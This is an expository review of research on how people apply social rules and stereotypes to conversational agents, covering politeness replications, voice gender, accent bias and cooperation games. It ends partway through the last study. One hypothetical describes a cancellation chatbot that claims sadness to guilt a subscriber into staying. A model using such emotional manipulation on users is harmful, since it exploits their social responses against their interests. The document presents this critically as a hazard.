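# Unendorsed social responses to human-like conversational agents: gender stereotypes, ethnic identification and the ethics of design

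## What is a social response to a machine, and when does a user not endorse it?

Conversational agents are programs that people talk or write to in ordinary language, such as chatbots, voice assistants and on-screen characters. Users often follow the same social rules with these agents as they do with people, even though they know the agents are software. They say please, take offence, and judge an agent's competence by how it sounds. Researchers have studied this behaviour since the early 1990s.

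A hypothetical user asks a voice assistant with a female-sounding voice why a laptop keeps losing its wireless connection, and gets a correct answer. On a questionnaire, the user then rates the assistant's knowledge of computers six out of ten. The user would have given it eight if the same words had come in a male-sounding voice. When a researcher suggests that the voice made the difference, the user sincerely denies it, saying that the answer seemed a little thin and that a program has no sex anyway.

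The user is not lying. W. W. Norton's *Automatic Versus Controlled Processing*, a passage from a social psychology textbook, says that people who report no prejudice but show some on indirect measures are probably sincere too, because they cannot see the bias. The laptop user could not easily have found the bias either, having heard only one voice. The gap between six and eight appears only when somebody compares people who heard one voice with people who heard the other, as Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University did in the 1990s.

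The voice in this example is a social cue, a feature that people associate with humans, as are names, faces, accents and the word "I". The low mark is a social response, meaning a behaviour or judgement towards a machine that follows a rule or expectation from dealings between people. Here the expectation is the stereotype that women know less about technology. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, distinguish the cue from the perceiver's interpretation of it, which they call a social signal. In this case the cue is the pitch of the voice, which is all the designer directly controls, and the signal is the listener's interpretation that a woman is speaking.

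Nass proposed a list of such cues in a 2004 article in Communications of the ACM: language, voice, a face, displays of emotion, interactivity, attention to the user, unpredictability, and filling a role that people have traditionally filled, such as teacher or telephone operator. He guessed that any one of them could prompt polite behaviour and that more of them would make it broader and more robust. A 1990s desktop computer had a few of these cues, while a current voice assistant has nearly all of them except a face, which many other agents do have. Lombard and Xu rank the cues differently. They hold that a face, eye gaze, gesture, a human-sounding voice or a humanlike or animal-like shape is enough by itself to prompt a social response, and they put language in a weaker class because its effect depends so much on the wording. They wrote in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot that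 could hold a long conversation about anything, and the low ranking of language is harder to defend now.

### The Media Equation and "Computers Are Social Actors"

The idea grew out of a Stanford research project that Nass ran with Byron Reeves, a fellow communication researcher. They would search the library for an established result about how people treat each other, for example that people like those who praise them even when the praise is undeserved. Then they would repeat the original experiment with a computer in place of one of the people, using the same measures, to see whether they got the same result.

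Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA, is the hypothesis that people automatically apply social rules to computers that give social cues. Nass (1992) was already using the name in *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk to a Stanford seminar. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) wrote in *Can computers be teammates?* that people behave "as if" a computer warranted human treatment, although they know that it does not.

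In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass made a much bolder claim, that media equal real life. They applied it to television and film as well as computers, to physical reactions (such as the jolt of attention when something on a screen moves towards the viewer) as well as social ones, and to everyone, including technology experts. They gave an evolutionary explanation, arguing that for nearly all of human history anything that acted socially was a person, so the brain never needed a way to tell a person from a convincing imitation. In their words, "Modern media now engage old brains." For conversational agents, only the narrower hypothesis matters, and it can be true even if the full equation is not.

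### Mindlessness

An evolutionary account explains why people might mistake a machine for a person, but it explains little about the thinking of somebody who knows it is a machine. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) offers an explanation borrowed from the psychologist Ellen Langer.

Langer studied how much of ordinary social life people conduct without attending to what is said. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) examined requests that were phrased as if they gave a reason but gave no real one, as when somebody asks to use a copying machine because they have to make copies. If a listener attends only to the phrasing, the empty reason should work as well as a good one. In *Matters of mind* (1992), Langer defined mindlessness as over-reliance on past categories and distinctions, which leaves a person oblivious to what is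 new in the present. Langer calls the opposite state mindfulness, though it has little to do with meditation. Psychologists still argue about how to classify it, and Aungle and Pagnini (2026) responded to a proposed definition of mindfulness that excludes it.

Mindlessness in this sense is not quite habit, since a single exposure can produce it. It is also not quite automatic processing, because Langer held that a person can think in a slow, controlled way and still be mindless if they never question the category they are thinking within. The laptop user fits this description fairly well. They may have weighed that mark for a full minute, but they never asked whether "woman" was a sensible category to apply to software.

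Nass and Moon give a similar account of how people respond to computers. The machine presents a few cues that, in the user's experience, have nearly always come from people. These cues call up a script, a stored expectation about how such encounters go. The user commits to the script early and stops attending to the evidence against it, still knowing that nobody is there but not applying that knowledge.

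Their review covers several sorts of script. In some cases people overuse social categories. When they hear a voice as female, or see a face as belonging to their own ethnic group, they apply to the agent whatever they believe about women or feel towards their own group. In other cases the script is an overlearned behaviour, a courtesy people have practised since childhood until they do it without deciding to. Politeness is the standard example, and returning favours is another. Labels can also shape people's responses. A person who accepts that a television set is a "news" set may rate its programmes accordingly and never reconsider the label, which is what Langer meant by a cognitive commitment.

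Nass and Moon admitted that their theory "fails to pinpoint precisely when and why mindless behavior will occur" (quoted in Lombard and Xu). They hold that a machine must show enough cues to prompt a social response, but they do not say how many are enough. This makes the theory awkward to test, because a failure to find a social response can always mean that the cues were too weak.

The stereotype about women and computers is also hard to reconcile with the old-brain explanation, because people learn it and no ancestral environment contained it. If social responses to machines rest on learned scripts, people may learn new ones after years with machines, and some of the responses may fade. If the responses rest on an evolved readiness to treat whatever seems human as human, they should last. Both explanations could be true of different cues, with a face more likely than a job title to trigger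 an evolved response.

### Why this is not the same as anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Schroeder and Epley (2016), in *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, treat attributing a humanlike mind as essential to it. A child who worries that the voice assistant gets lonely at night is anthropomorphising it and holds a false belief about it.

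An experienced programmer can tone down a complaint about a program because the program itself asked for feedback, without believing that it has human characteristics. Nass and Moon reserved "anthropomorphism" for a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics", and they argued that the people in their studies, adults with long experience of computers, held no such belief. Earlier, in the 1992 talk, Nass had described the same sort of behaviour as anthropomorphism among computer-sophisticated people.

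Correcting people can help show whether they believe an agent has feelings or are responding mindlessly. Somebody who thinks that an agent has feelings can learn that it has none, and the behaviour that rested on the belief ought then to change. Somebody who responds mindlessly already knows this, so a reminder adds no information, though it may briefly restore attention. The belief also has consequences that the mindless response lacks. *Social Cognition Unbound*, a review article on anthropomorphism, points out that whether people see an agent as humanlike bears on whether they hold it accountable and think it worthy of moral care. The programmer who softens the complaint, for example, may have no view on whether anyone should protect the program.

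Lombard and Xu do not separate the terms this way. They distinguish mindless anthropomorphism, which many strong cues trigger without effort, from mindful anthropomorphism, in which a person deliberately attributes human traits to a thing with few cues, as when a driver names a much-loved car. The scheme usefully covers both ends of the range. But the driver does not sincerely believe that the car is a person, just as the programmer does not believe that the program is one, so the scheme leaves out the question of belief that Nass and Moon's usage includes.

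Reeves and Nass also considered whether users are being courteous to the programmer behind the machine, or playing along, as an audience does at a play. They rejected both explanations, partly because the people in their experiments reported doing neither. The difference matters because users who are being kind to a programmer or enjoying a pretence have a reason that they can state and endorse, while mindless users do not.

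### When a user does not endorse the response

A further idea, reflective endorsement, helps to judge whether a social response is bad for the person who has it. A person endorses a response in this sense if they approve of it once they know they have it and what caused it. The response is unendorsed if they would not approve. For someone who does not yet know, the test is what they would think if they found out.

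Writing about CASA tends to conflate approval with awareness. Reeves and Nass wrote that people respond socially to media although they think it unreasonable and do not recognise themselves in the description. In the textbook chapter *The Media Equation of Byron Reeves & Clifford Nass*, Griffin compares these denials to what the psychologist Philip Zimbardo called the "not me" syndrome, the belief that circumstances sway only other people. But denying a social response is a factual claim, which is different from disapproving of the response. A person can wrongly believe they did not respond socially and, on learning that they did, have no objection.

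Users may not object to a social response even if they are unaware of it. For example, when a chatbot asks a user how well it did, the user may answer more kindly than if a stranger had asked, without noticing. If told about this, the user might well not mind, or even be pleased. Nass also saw politeness to computers favorably. He thought it came from people's best impulse, which is to err on the side of kindness.

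The laptop user, by contrast, knows that they have a low opinion of the assistant's expertise but is mistaken about the cause of this response. They think they gave the low mark because the answer lacked detail. If they believe that women are as good with computers as men, they would presumably disown the mark on learning its real cause.

Suppose that a subscriber tries to cancel a service through a chatbot, which replies that it will be sad to see them go. The subscriber feels guilty and knows that the reply caused the guilt. They think it absurd to feel guilty towards a chatbot, but they keep the subscription for another month anyway. Reeves and Nass give a similar example of a frightened filmgoer who mutters "it's only a movie". They wrote that the reminder offers a way out of the fear but makes the plot hard to follow.

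Last, some people are aware of their social responses and content with them. Someone who says good night to a voice assistant every evening may know exactly why they do it and enjoy it. Nass drew a similar contrast with people who plead with a car to start, who are well aware that they are behaving socially.

People can move from one of these positions to another, most obviously when somebody tells them what they have been doing. Once the laptop user learns about the voice, they can no longer be mistaken about the cause, and will either mind it or not.

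The laptop user's response is a hazard because it applies a stereotype that the user rejects, and the user already has a satisfying explanation for it, so nothing prompts them to correct it. They may also disbelieve a correct answer and pay for a repair they did not need. A response that the user is wholly unaware of is likewise a hazard if the user would object on finding out, which can depend on the setting. Kindness to a chatbot does no harm in conversation, but if it raises the score in a customer survey that the chatbot conducts about itself, other buyers will rely on the inflated score, and the user might object to that.

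The subscriber's guilt is a hazard too, though being aware of it gives them some defence. They can argue with the feeling, complain, or switch to another company. How well this protects them depends on how easily people can override a social response. Reeves and Nass thought that people could do so only with effort, rarely when tired or distracted, and never for long. If they were right, a company that profits from the guilt can rely on a fair number of subscribers being too tired or distracted to resist it.

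The person who says good night to the assistant does not have this problem, but their contentment does not answer every objection. Someone may be happy ordering a female-voiced assistant about and still start to treat the women around them the same way. And if an agent flatters its user, the flattery may be part of the reason the user approves of the relationship, which makes their approval weaker evidence that the relationship is good for them.

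## Do people still apply social rules to machines?

These hazards matter mainly if people respond to machines socially. The best-known evidence that they do is about thirty years old, and researchers still cite it as settled. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), a paper on politeness and moral language in conversations with AI, repeats that people unconsciously extend politeness, reciprocity and stereotypes to computers. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) also credits Reeves and Nass with demonstrating this, but adds that the experiments typically involved one session with a computer that followed fixed rules. The standard example is an experiment on politeness, and attempts to repeat it have gone badly.

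### The politeness experiment

People tend to give kinder feedback on a talk when the speaker asks for it than when someone else does. Nass and colleagues reasoned that if people apply this rule to computers, they should rate a computer's performance more highly when that computer asks them than when a different one does. They reported the result in 1994, and *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) sets out the full procedure.

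Each participant used a text-only desktop computer that would teach them some facts, test them and score the test. In the tutoring session, it showed 20 facts about American culture, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and the participant marked how much they already knew about each. The experimenter had said that the computer would choose the facts from a set of a thousand to suit the participant's knowledge, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order. The cover story was meant to make people feel they were interacting with the computer, not just reading from it.

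Participants then took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions. They believed that the questions had correct answers, but they did not. The computer told every participant that they had got the same eight right. After each question, it also displayed praise for its own teaching, saying that it had supplied very useful facts and had therefore performed extremely well, which made it clear what a polite answer would be.

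Finally, participants rated the tutoring and the scoring on 21 items, with adjectives such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm", either on the computer they had just used, on an identical computer in another room, or on paper. The experimenters had made the machine as impersonal as they could. It had no voice, face or name, and its messages called it "this computer", never "I", and did not mention feelings.

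The ten people who rated the computer on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6 out of ten, and the ten who rated it on another computer gave it 4.5. Ratings in the first group also varied less. Nass and colleagues took this as a further sign of politeness, since they expected honest opinions to vary more than white lies. They found the same pattern in a second study of 30 people, using computers that spoke.

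### The replication of 2023

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands. This direct replication followed the original procedure as closely as possible, using the original scripts and materials. The main changes were a modern computer, a much larger sample and the removal of the paper group. Of the 132 participants, 74 rated the computer on the machine they had used and 58 on the one next door.

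Both groups gave it an average rating of 5.7. The effect size was negligible (d = -0.03, where d is the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread). The ratings were also no more uniform on the same computer than on the other one.

One explanation is that the original result was largely luck. The published statistics imply a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations, whereas effects in social psychology average closer to 0.4. With only ten people in a group, a gap must reach roughly 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If people in the 1990s were slightly polite to computers, with a true gap of 0.3, an experiment of this size would have detected it about one time in ten. Those detections would have happened only because the same-computer group happened to include unusually generous people, which made the gap look at least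 three times its real size. Journals prefer significant results, so these lucky experiments are the most likely to be published, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse.

Two positive studies in succession are less likely to be due to luck than one, although both came from the same laboratory and both had groups of ten. Heyselaar's sample was large enough to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation, so an effect of the original size would almost certainly have shown up. But the margin of error, calculated from the group sizes, is about a third of a standard deviation in either direction, so people may still be a little polite to desktop computers.

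### Has the novelty worn off?

If the original effect was real, something has changed since, and Heyselaar favours the explanation that computers have lost their novelty. The Stanford students of the early 1990s used computers every day, but mostly for word processing and email, so a computer that taught them and then commented on its own teaching would have been quite new to them. Kiesler and Sproull had already suggested in 1997 that people respond socially to computers only until they get used to them. Von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010) call this the innovation hypothesis in *It doesn't matter what you are!*

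Heyselaar cites studies in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but lost the advantage after three weeks. In another study, people who talked to the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks found it less likable and felt less intimacy with each conversation. Heyselaar also argues that the results of past experiments varied with the age of the technology. People responded socially to a talking car navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to robots in 2021.

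Children's progress with a robot tutor is weak evidence that novelty explains the gap in ratings between Nass's two computer groups. Both groups used the same novel tutor, so if novelty simply makes people like a machine more, it should have raised both groups' ratings without producing a gap. Novelty can explain the gap only if people who had never encountered a computer that behaved socially had not yet learned to disregard the behaviour. That is plausible and fits the view that social responses rest on learned scripts, but the children's progress has little bearing on it.

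Heyselaar also sorts past experiments rather conveniently. Heyselaar explains a negative result from 2003 by saying that text-based chatbots were no longer novel by then, although few people in 2003 can have had much experience of them. Heyselaar counts as a success a 2018 experiment in which Carolus and colleagues asked 108 people to rate a smartphone. Participants rated the phone more kindly when they answered on it than when they answered on their own phone. But there was no difference between answering on the phone being rated and answering on another phone that wasn't their own, which is the closest match to Nass's comparison.

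Perhaps the interface was too bare to prompt a social response. Heyselaar deliberately used a plain desktop computer because Reeves and Nass had claimed that the response is automatic and universal, but most current agents give far more social cues. However, the original participants responded to an equally bare machine, so this explanation only works if people need more cues today than they did then. That may be because they are now used to machines with voices and faces, which is a version of the novelty explanation.

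Heyselaar raises another possibility, which would be consistent with the theory. Students in 2022 may have assumed that all computers share data over a network. If so, they would have expected the tutoring computer to receive their answers whichever room they answered in, and they may have been polite in both. The averages fit this rather well. If politeness had disappeared, one might expect both groups to drop to about 4.5, the old figure for the other computer, but both averaged about the same as the old polite group. However, students in Nijmegen in 2022 may use rating scales differently from Stanford students thirty years earlier. The paper questionnaire would have helped to settle this, because students would not have thought it was connected to a network. Heyselaar dropped it because answers on paper and on screen can differ for reasons unrelated to politeness.

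### A robot that asks how it did

If either the bare interface or lost novelty explains the failure, people should be polite again when a humanoid robot asks the questions, because it gives many social cues and is still new to most people. Leichtmann and Nitsch checked this in 2020 with a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with a different procedure.

In one experiment, 107 students at a military university in Munich talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a robot that moves its head and arms as it speaks. A hidden operator controlled it. Pepper asked about pets and favourite colours, and said that the bare laboratory walls made it uncomfortable and that it planned to paint them glitter-pink. The students then rated Pepper aloud, answering questions from Pepper itself, a smaller robot or a tablet computer. Only five had taken part in a robot experiment before.

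The robot Pepper scored 3.05 out of five for likability when it asked the questions itself, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked, but the differences were not statistically significant. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, the entry on the 1999 paper in a public atlas of replications, omits Heyselaar's replication, lists this study as the only one and records it as failed.

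With about 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and the gap between the two robots was in the polite direction. The conversation may also have been too short and pleasant to give anyone an unkind opinion to hide. But the students should have been franker with a tablet than with the robot they were judging, and they were not. This is a particular problem for the novelty explanation, because they had hardly had time to get used to robots.

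### Agents compared with people

Politeness is only one social rule, and the experiments on it compare one machine with another. To find out whether people treat an agent as they would a person, researchers have to put a person in the agent's place. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that did so and combined 468 effect sizes from 146 of them. The other 16 measured responses that too few studies had examined to combine the results. The agents included chatbots, on-screen characters and robots. In every study the human and the agent played the same role and performed equally well, though they might look or sound different. Often the "human" was an actor with a script, or a program that participants believed was a person.

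The table gives some of the results. The gap is Hedges' g, which, like d, is in standard deviations. A negative number means people showed less of the response to agents than to humans.

| Response | Gap (g) | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency attributed to the partner | -0.71 | -1.16 to -0.25 | 11 |
| Prosocial behaviour | -0.65 | -0.82 to -0.48 | 9 |
| Responsibility attributed to the partner | -0.51 | -0.72 to -0.30 | 12 |
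| Perceived competence | -0.46 | -0.61 to -0.30 | 23 |
| Moral engagement | -0.38 | -0.48 to -0.27 | 8 |
| Perceived likeability | -0.35 | -0.54 to -0.16 | 28 |
| Perceived social presence | -0.28 | -0.52 to -0.05 | 9 |
| Trust, as people report it | -0.11 | -0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Trust, as people act on it | -0.02 | -0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Social alignment | 0.00 | -0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | -0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |

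Agency here means the capacity to act intentionally. Prosocial behaviour includes sharing money in a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum with another. Moral engagement covers moral acts, moral intentions and feelings of guilt. Social alignment covers taking the partner's advice, coordinating movements with them and keeping a suitable distance from them.

People are clearly less generous to agents than to other people, and feel less bound by morality in dealing with them. Only nine studies cover generosity and eight cover morality, but their results agree closely. People still show agents some generosity. Zhou and colleagues mention experiments with Cyberball, an online ball-tossing game in which players can leave somebody out. Participants made it up to an agent that the others had excluded, as they do for a person, but less so.

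A near-zero difference in trust or self-disclosure could mean that there is no difference or that the data are too poor to reveal one. Zhou and colleagues used a Bayesian analysis to weigh these two possibilities directly. For trust shown in behaviour, social alignment and self-disclosure, the data favoured no difference by more than ten to one. For self-reported trust, they favoured it by only about three to one, so a small difference may exist.

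People apparently rate agents as less competent and likeable than humans largely because the agents look like robots. When the agent and the human looked different, agents scored 0.54 lower on likeability and 0.61 lower on competence. When their appearance matched, so that participants had mainly the partner's supposed identity to judge by, the likeability gap was a negligible 0.06 and the competence gap was 0.17.

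Results also differ between imagined and real interactions. People who imagined an interaction attributed much less responsibility to an agent than to a human (a gap of 0.63), but in real-time interactions the gap was 0.19 and not statistically significant. Only three studies of responsibility used real interactions, so the finding is tentative. It suggests that people's general opinions about machines may not predict how they treat one when they interact with it, as Reeves and Nass argued.

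The meta-analysis also allows a rough check of the novelty explanation. If social responses fade as people get used to agents, the gap between agents and humans should have widened over the period the studies cover, 2003 to 2024. Zhou and colleagues tested publication year and found that it did not reliably change ratings of competence, likeability, agency or responsibility. Each of these tests used between 11 and 28 studies, so they could have missed a gradual trend. Zhou and colleagues did not test generosity or moral engagement, because those results varied too little between studies.

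Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, and none of the studies they found on generative AI met their criteria. In the studies they included, most of the agents followed fixed rules, used older machine learning or had a hidden human operator, and most participants interacted with them only once. Zhou and colleagues present the results as a baseline from before generative AI.

### CASA and the threshold model

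If CASA is right that cues trigger social rules automatically, users should respond the same way whether they believe a person or a program is producing the cues. The strongest form of the hypothesis therefore predicts a gap of about zero for every response in the table.

The main rival is the threshold model of social influence, which the psychologist Jim Blascovich and colleagues published in 2002. As von der Pütten and colleagues explain it, a virtual character influences people socially once they feel that they are communicating meaningfully with somebody. That feeling depends on whether they believe a human controls the character and on how realistically it behaves. The character needs only a little realism to cross the threshold if people believe it is human, but a great deal if they know it is a program, and without that they do not respond to it socially.

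Von der Pütten and colleagues tested the two theories against each other. Participants talked about themselves to an on-screen character. Half believed that a person was controlling it, and half believed that it was a program. Within each half, some participants saw a character that reacted like an attentive listener, and others saw one that did not react. Participants' beliefs hardly affected how they judged the character or behaved towards it, but its reactions affected both. This result favours a version of CASA in which a few cues are enough for some social response and further cues strengthen it.

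In other studies, people's responses depended more on whether they believed they were dealing with a human. In a 2007 study by Aharoni and Fridlund, summarised by von der Pütten and colleagues, all participants heard the same kind of recorded interviewer. Those who thought it was human smiled more and did more to fill the silences, but they did not rate the interviewer differently. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis in which characters that people took to be human had more social influence than those they took to be programs. That review pooled every kind of response into a single measure, so it could not show which responses depend on belief.

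According to Zhou and colleagues, the threshold model allows for some variation between responses. What people believe about a partner should affect their deliberate responses, while automatic, low-level ones should be the same for humans and agents. Much of the table fits this prediction. People treat agents differently from humans when they decide how much money to share or whom to blame, but not when they match a partner's movements without deciding to. But telling a partner something personal and risking money on them are usually deliberate too, and people do both about as readily with an agent as with a human.

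Neither theory explains the whole pattern. Zhou and colleagues conclude instead that people value agents as highly as humans for what they can do, but much less for their own sake. Relying on a partner or taking its advice can benefit the user whether the partner is a human or a program. Giving it money benefits only the partner, and people who know that it is a program may think there is nobody to benefit. People may also respond to humans and agents equally on average, but for different reasons. For example, someone might confide in a friend because the friend cares, and in a chatbot because it will not gossip.

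On this view the failed politeness experiments are less surprising, since a kind evaluation is a small favour to the machine. But a listener who trusts a female voice less on a technical question is not doing the agent a favour, so people may still apply stereotypes to machines even if they are no longer polite to them.

### Studies with newer chatbots

Some 2026 studies test social cues in more modern agents. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) nearly replicates a 2019 experiment by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen on customer-service chatbots that write in a personal, conversational style. The style still made the chatbot seem more socially present, which in turn improved people's attitude to the brand, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2019. The style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed. The effects may have shrunk because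 users have got used to friendly chatbots. It could equally be the winner's curse again, since effects often shrink in replications.

In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues applied the method of the earlier Stanford experiments to a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots. People tend to affiliate with others who share their psychological traits, and the researchers tested whether this also happens with an AI. In three experiments, each with 100 people, they instructed the model to write as if it were anxious or not, extroverted or introverted, or similar or opposite to the participant in personality. Participants knew throughout that the system was artificial, but they still felt more affinity with one that resembled them. This is a social response in Nass's sense, though not necessarily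 a mindless one, since an introvert might have good reasons to prefer a quieter chatbot.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly the effect of believing that a partner is human or an AI. University students in Germany spent about 15 minutes answering questions in turn with an unseen partner of the same gender. Real students had written some of the partner's answers in advance, and PaLM 2, a Google language model playing fictional students, had written the rest. The researchers told some participants that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of who had written the answers, so both groups read the same material.

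When the questions were personal, participants who believed their partner was an AI felt less close to it afterwards than those who believed it was human (3.72 against 4.17 on a nine-step scale, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation). They also wrote less, about 182 words against 198. But they disclosed just as much about themselves, as measured by the share of their words that concerned themselves, their emotions or other people, and they still felt about one step closer to their partner by the end of the conversation.

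The results for self-disclosure are what one would expect from Zhou and colleagues' baseline. The drop in closeness contradicts strict CASA, because only the label can have caused it, but the drop is small compared with the closeness that people still developed. A lack of realism did not limit closeness with the AI. Among participants who believed their partner was human, the model's answers to personal questions produced more closeness than the real students' answers did (4.48 against 3.85), apparently because the fictional students revealed more about themselves.

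PaLM 2 was already dated when the study came out, and its answers were prepared in advance, so it never responded to what participants wrote. A current chatbot responds to what the user has just said and can remember it the next day. By Nass's account, both are strong social cues, so these experiments may well understate how socially people respond to current agents.

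## How does an agent's apparent gender change what users do?

Companies have usually given voice assistants female voices. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants*, cite a 2019 estimate that about 70 per cent of assistants offered only a female voice, and mention the worry that this reinforces the association of women with assistant roles. If people apply gender stereotypes to machines, an assistant's voice may also affect whether users believe its answers, take its advice or treat it fairly.

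### Male and female tutors

Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested this with 40 participants in *Are machines gender neutral?*. A computer with a recorded male or female voice taught participants about two topics, "computers and technology" and "love and relationships". A second computer with a different voice then praised the first one's teaching, and participants rated both computers. The researchers removed every hint of gender except the voices and did not mislead participants about where the voices came from.

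Participants showed all three stereotypical responses that the study looked for. They gave a male-voiced computer more credit for its praise than a female-voiced one, and found the praise more convincing. They also thought the female-voiced tutor was more informative than the male-voiced one about love and relationships, but less informative about technology. Nass and Reeves had already reported the pattern in a research summary that Stanford News quoted in 1995, adding that female voices seemed "more nurturing". Some women complained about the findings, perhaps because a designer could read them as advice to use a male voice for anything technical.

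With only 40 participants, the experiment has the same weakness as the early politeness studies, and luck may have exaggerated its results.

### A repeat with modern voices

Jones and Zellou (2024), in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, ran a conceptual replication of the tutoring part with 85 students at the University of California, Davis. The students worked online with a pretend app, TutorBot, which used Amazon's commercial synthetic voices. Jones and Zellou wrote new facts for it because the original paper listed only some of its facts, and those were outdated ("The more wire a computer has, the more slowly it runs").

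Each student heard ten facts on one topic in a male or female voice, then ten on the other topic in a voice of the other gender. The facts also appeared as text on screen. After each session, the students tried to recognise which statements they had heard and rated TutorBot from 0 to 100 for competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likability.

Overall, male and female voices received much the same ratings, and students remembered the facts about equally well from both. But these averages can hide the effect of the stereotype. If students applied it, female voices would do better on love and relationships and worse on computers, and the two effects would cancel out in an average over both topics. Testing for the stereotype therefore requires looking at the interaction of voice and topic, meaning how far the effect of the voice depends on what it is teaching.

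For competence, the interaction was 0.15 in the predicted direction (p = 0.11). If the stereotype had no effect, chance would produce an interaction at least this large about one time in nine. Jones and Zellou do not state the units, but the figures look like standard deviations, coded so that the actual gap is twice the number given. If so, TutorBot scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher for competence when its voice fitted the topic than when it did not, with a 95 per cent interval from just below zero to about 0.65.

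The result is therefore compatible with no stereotyping or with a good deal of it. If the true gap were 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment this precise would find a significant result only about 40 per cent of the time. For a gap of 0.5 standard deviations, it would do so about 80 per cent of the time, so the result is some evidence against a very strong stereotype.

The design made the test of the stereotype less precise than the other comparisons. Some students heard a female voice on love and a male voice on computers, both of which fitted the stereotype, and others heard the reverse. No student heard both arrangements, so the test compares two groups of students. If one group happened to mark more generously in general, that would look like stereotyping or hide it.

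Results for the other ratings are mixed. The interaction for helpfulness was also 0.15 (p = 0.08), which Jones and Zellou call a hint of the old result. For knowledge it was only 0.01. Knowledge is probably the closest of the four ratings to what Nass and colleagues measured, so this near-zero interaction is the study's strongest evidence against their finding.

Jones and Zellou suggest that gender norms may have changed since the 1990s. They also cite a 2020 study by Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg in which users still rated a female-voiced assistant as more likable and less competent than a male-voiced one. Jones and Zellou did not repeat the part of the original experiment in which one computer praised another, so their results don't show whether praise still sounds more convincing in a male voice.

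The students also may not have thought of the voices as male and female. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite research in which people sometimes regarded female-voiced assistants as neutral or as something else. In *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender*, Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues (2026) found that a third of the studies they reviewed gave an agent a gender without measuring whether people perceived it. They mention Pepper, the robot from the politeness experiment in Munich, which people may see as a boy in Japan and as a woman in the West. Jones and Zellou do not describe checking how the students perceived the voices, although people can tell male from female voices more easily than they can identify the gender of a robot like Pepper.

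### Accents

The same experiment did find a bias against foreign accents. About half the students heard a standard American accent and the rest heard a Castilian Spanish one. Students rated the Spanish-accented TutorBot less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful. The gaps were about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations, if those are the units. It also scored lower on likability, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and neither was the small difference in how well students remembered the facts.

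This matches how American students treat human teachers. Jones and Zellou describe experiments by Donald Rubin and colleagues in which students who perceived a strong foreign accent judged the speaker a poorer teacher. Listeners sometimes perceived such an accent in a native speaker's speech because they believed the speaker was foreign.

The TutorBot result has another possible explanation. Jones and Zellou produced the accent by having Amazon's Spanish voices read English sentences, and a synthetic voice reading a language it was not built for may sound like worse software. Students who marked it down for that reason would be judging its quality rather than showing prejudice about Spaniards. Each accent also had only one male and one female voice, so any oddity in a single voice would have affected the result. Recordings of people with different accents would help separate the two explanations.

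For competence, the experiment does not establish whether the bias from accent or from the gender stereotype is larger. The coefficients, 0.22 for accent and 0.15 for the gender stereotype, are too close together, given that each has a standard error of 0.09. Only the accent coefficient passes the conventional test of significance, but this does not mean that accent matters to users and gender does not, as the study's title might suggest.

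### Who gets cooperation, and who gets exploited

People may not treat an agent the way they rate it. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) recruited 402 people in the United Kingdom to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for money. In this game, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate ("go team") or defect ("go solo"). Two cooperators get 70 points each, two defectors get 30 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 100. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

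Participants played one round with each of ten partners. The first two, presented as a human and a bot, had no stated gender and served to familiarise participants with the game. Of the other eight, four were labelled human and four AI. In each set of four, one was described as male, one as female, one as "non-binary/fluid" and one as not identifying with any gender. All the partners were fictitious, and a program picked their moves at random, so only the labels could make participants treat them differently.

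In every round, participants also predicted what their partner would do, and Bazazi and colleagues inferred a motive from the prediction and the choice together. Someone who cooperates and expects the partner to cooperate is seeking mutual benefit, while someone who defects and expects the partner to cooperate is exploiting them. Someone who defects and expects the partner to defect may be selfish or just protecting themselves, and Bazazi and colleagues treat this mainly as distrust. Someone who cooperates despite expecting the partner to defect may be acting out of moral conviction or may not have thought it through.

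The study's summary emphasises exploitation, which means defecting against a partner one expects to cooperate. Exploitation made up 48.6 per cent of defections against female-labelled partners and 18.4 per cent of defections against male-labelled partners, with human and AI partners combined. But participants defected against only 41.4 per cent of female-labelled partners, compared with 60.3 per cent of male-labelled partners. They therefore exploited about 20 per cent of all female-labelled partners and 11 per cent of all male-labelled partners. The difference is real, but much smaller than the one between 48.6 and 18.4.

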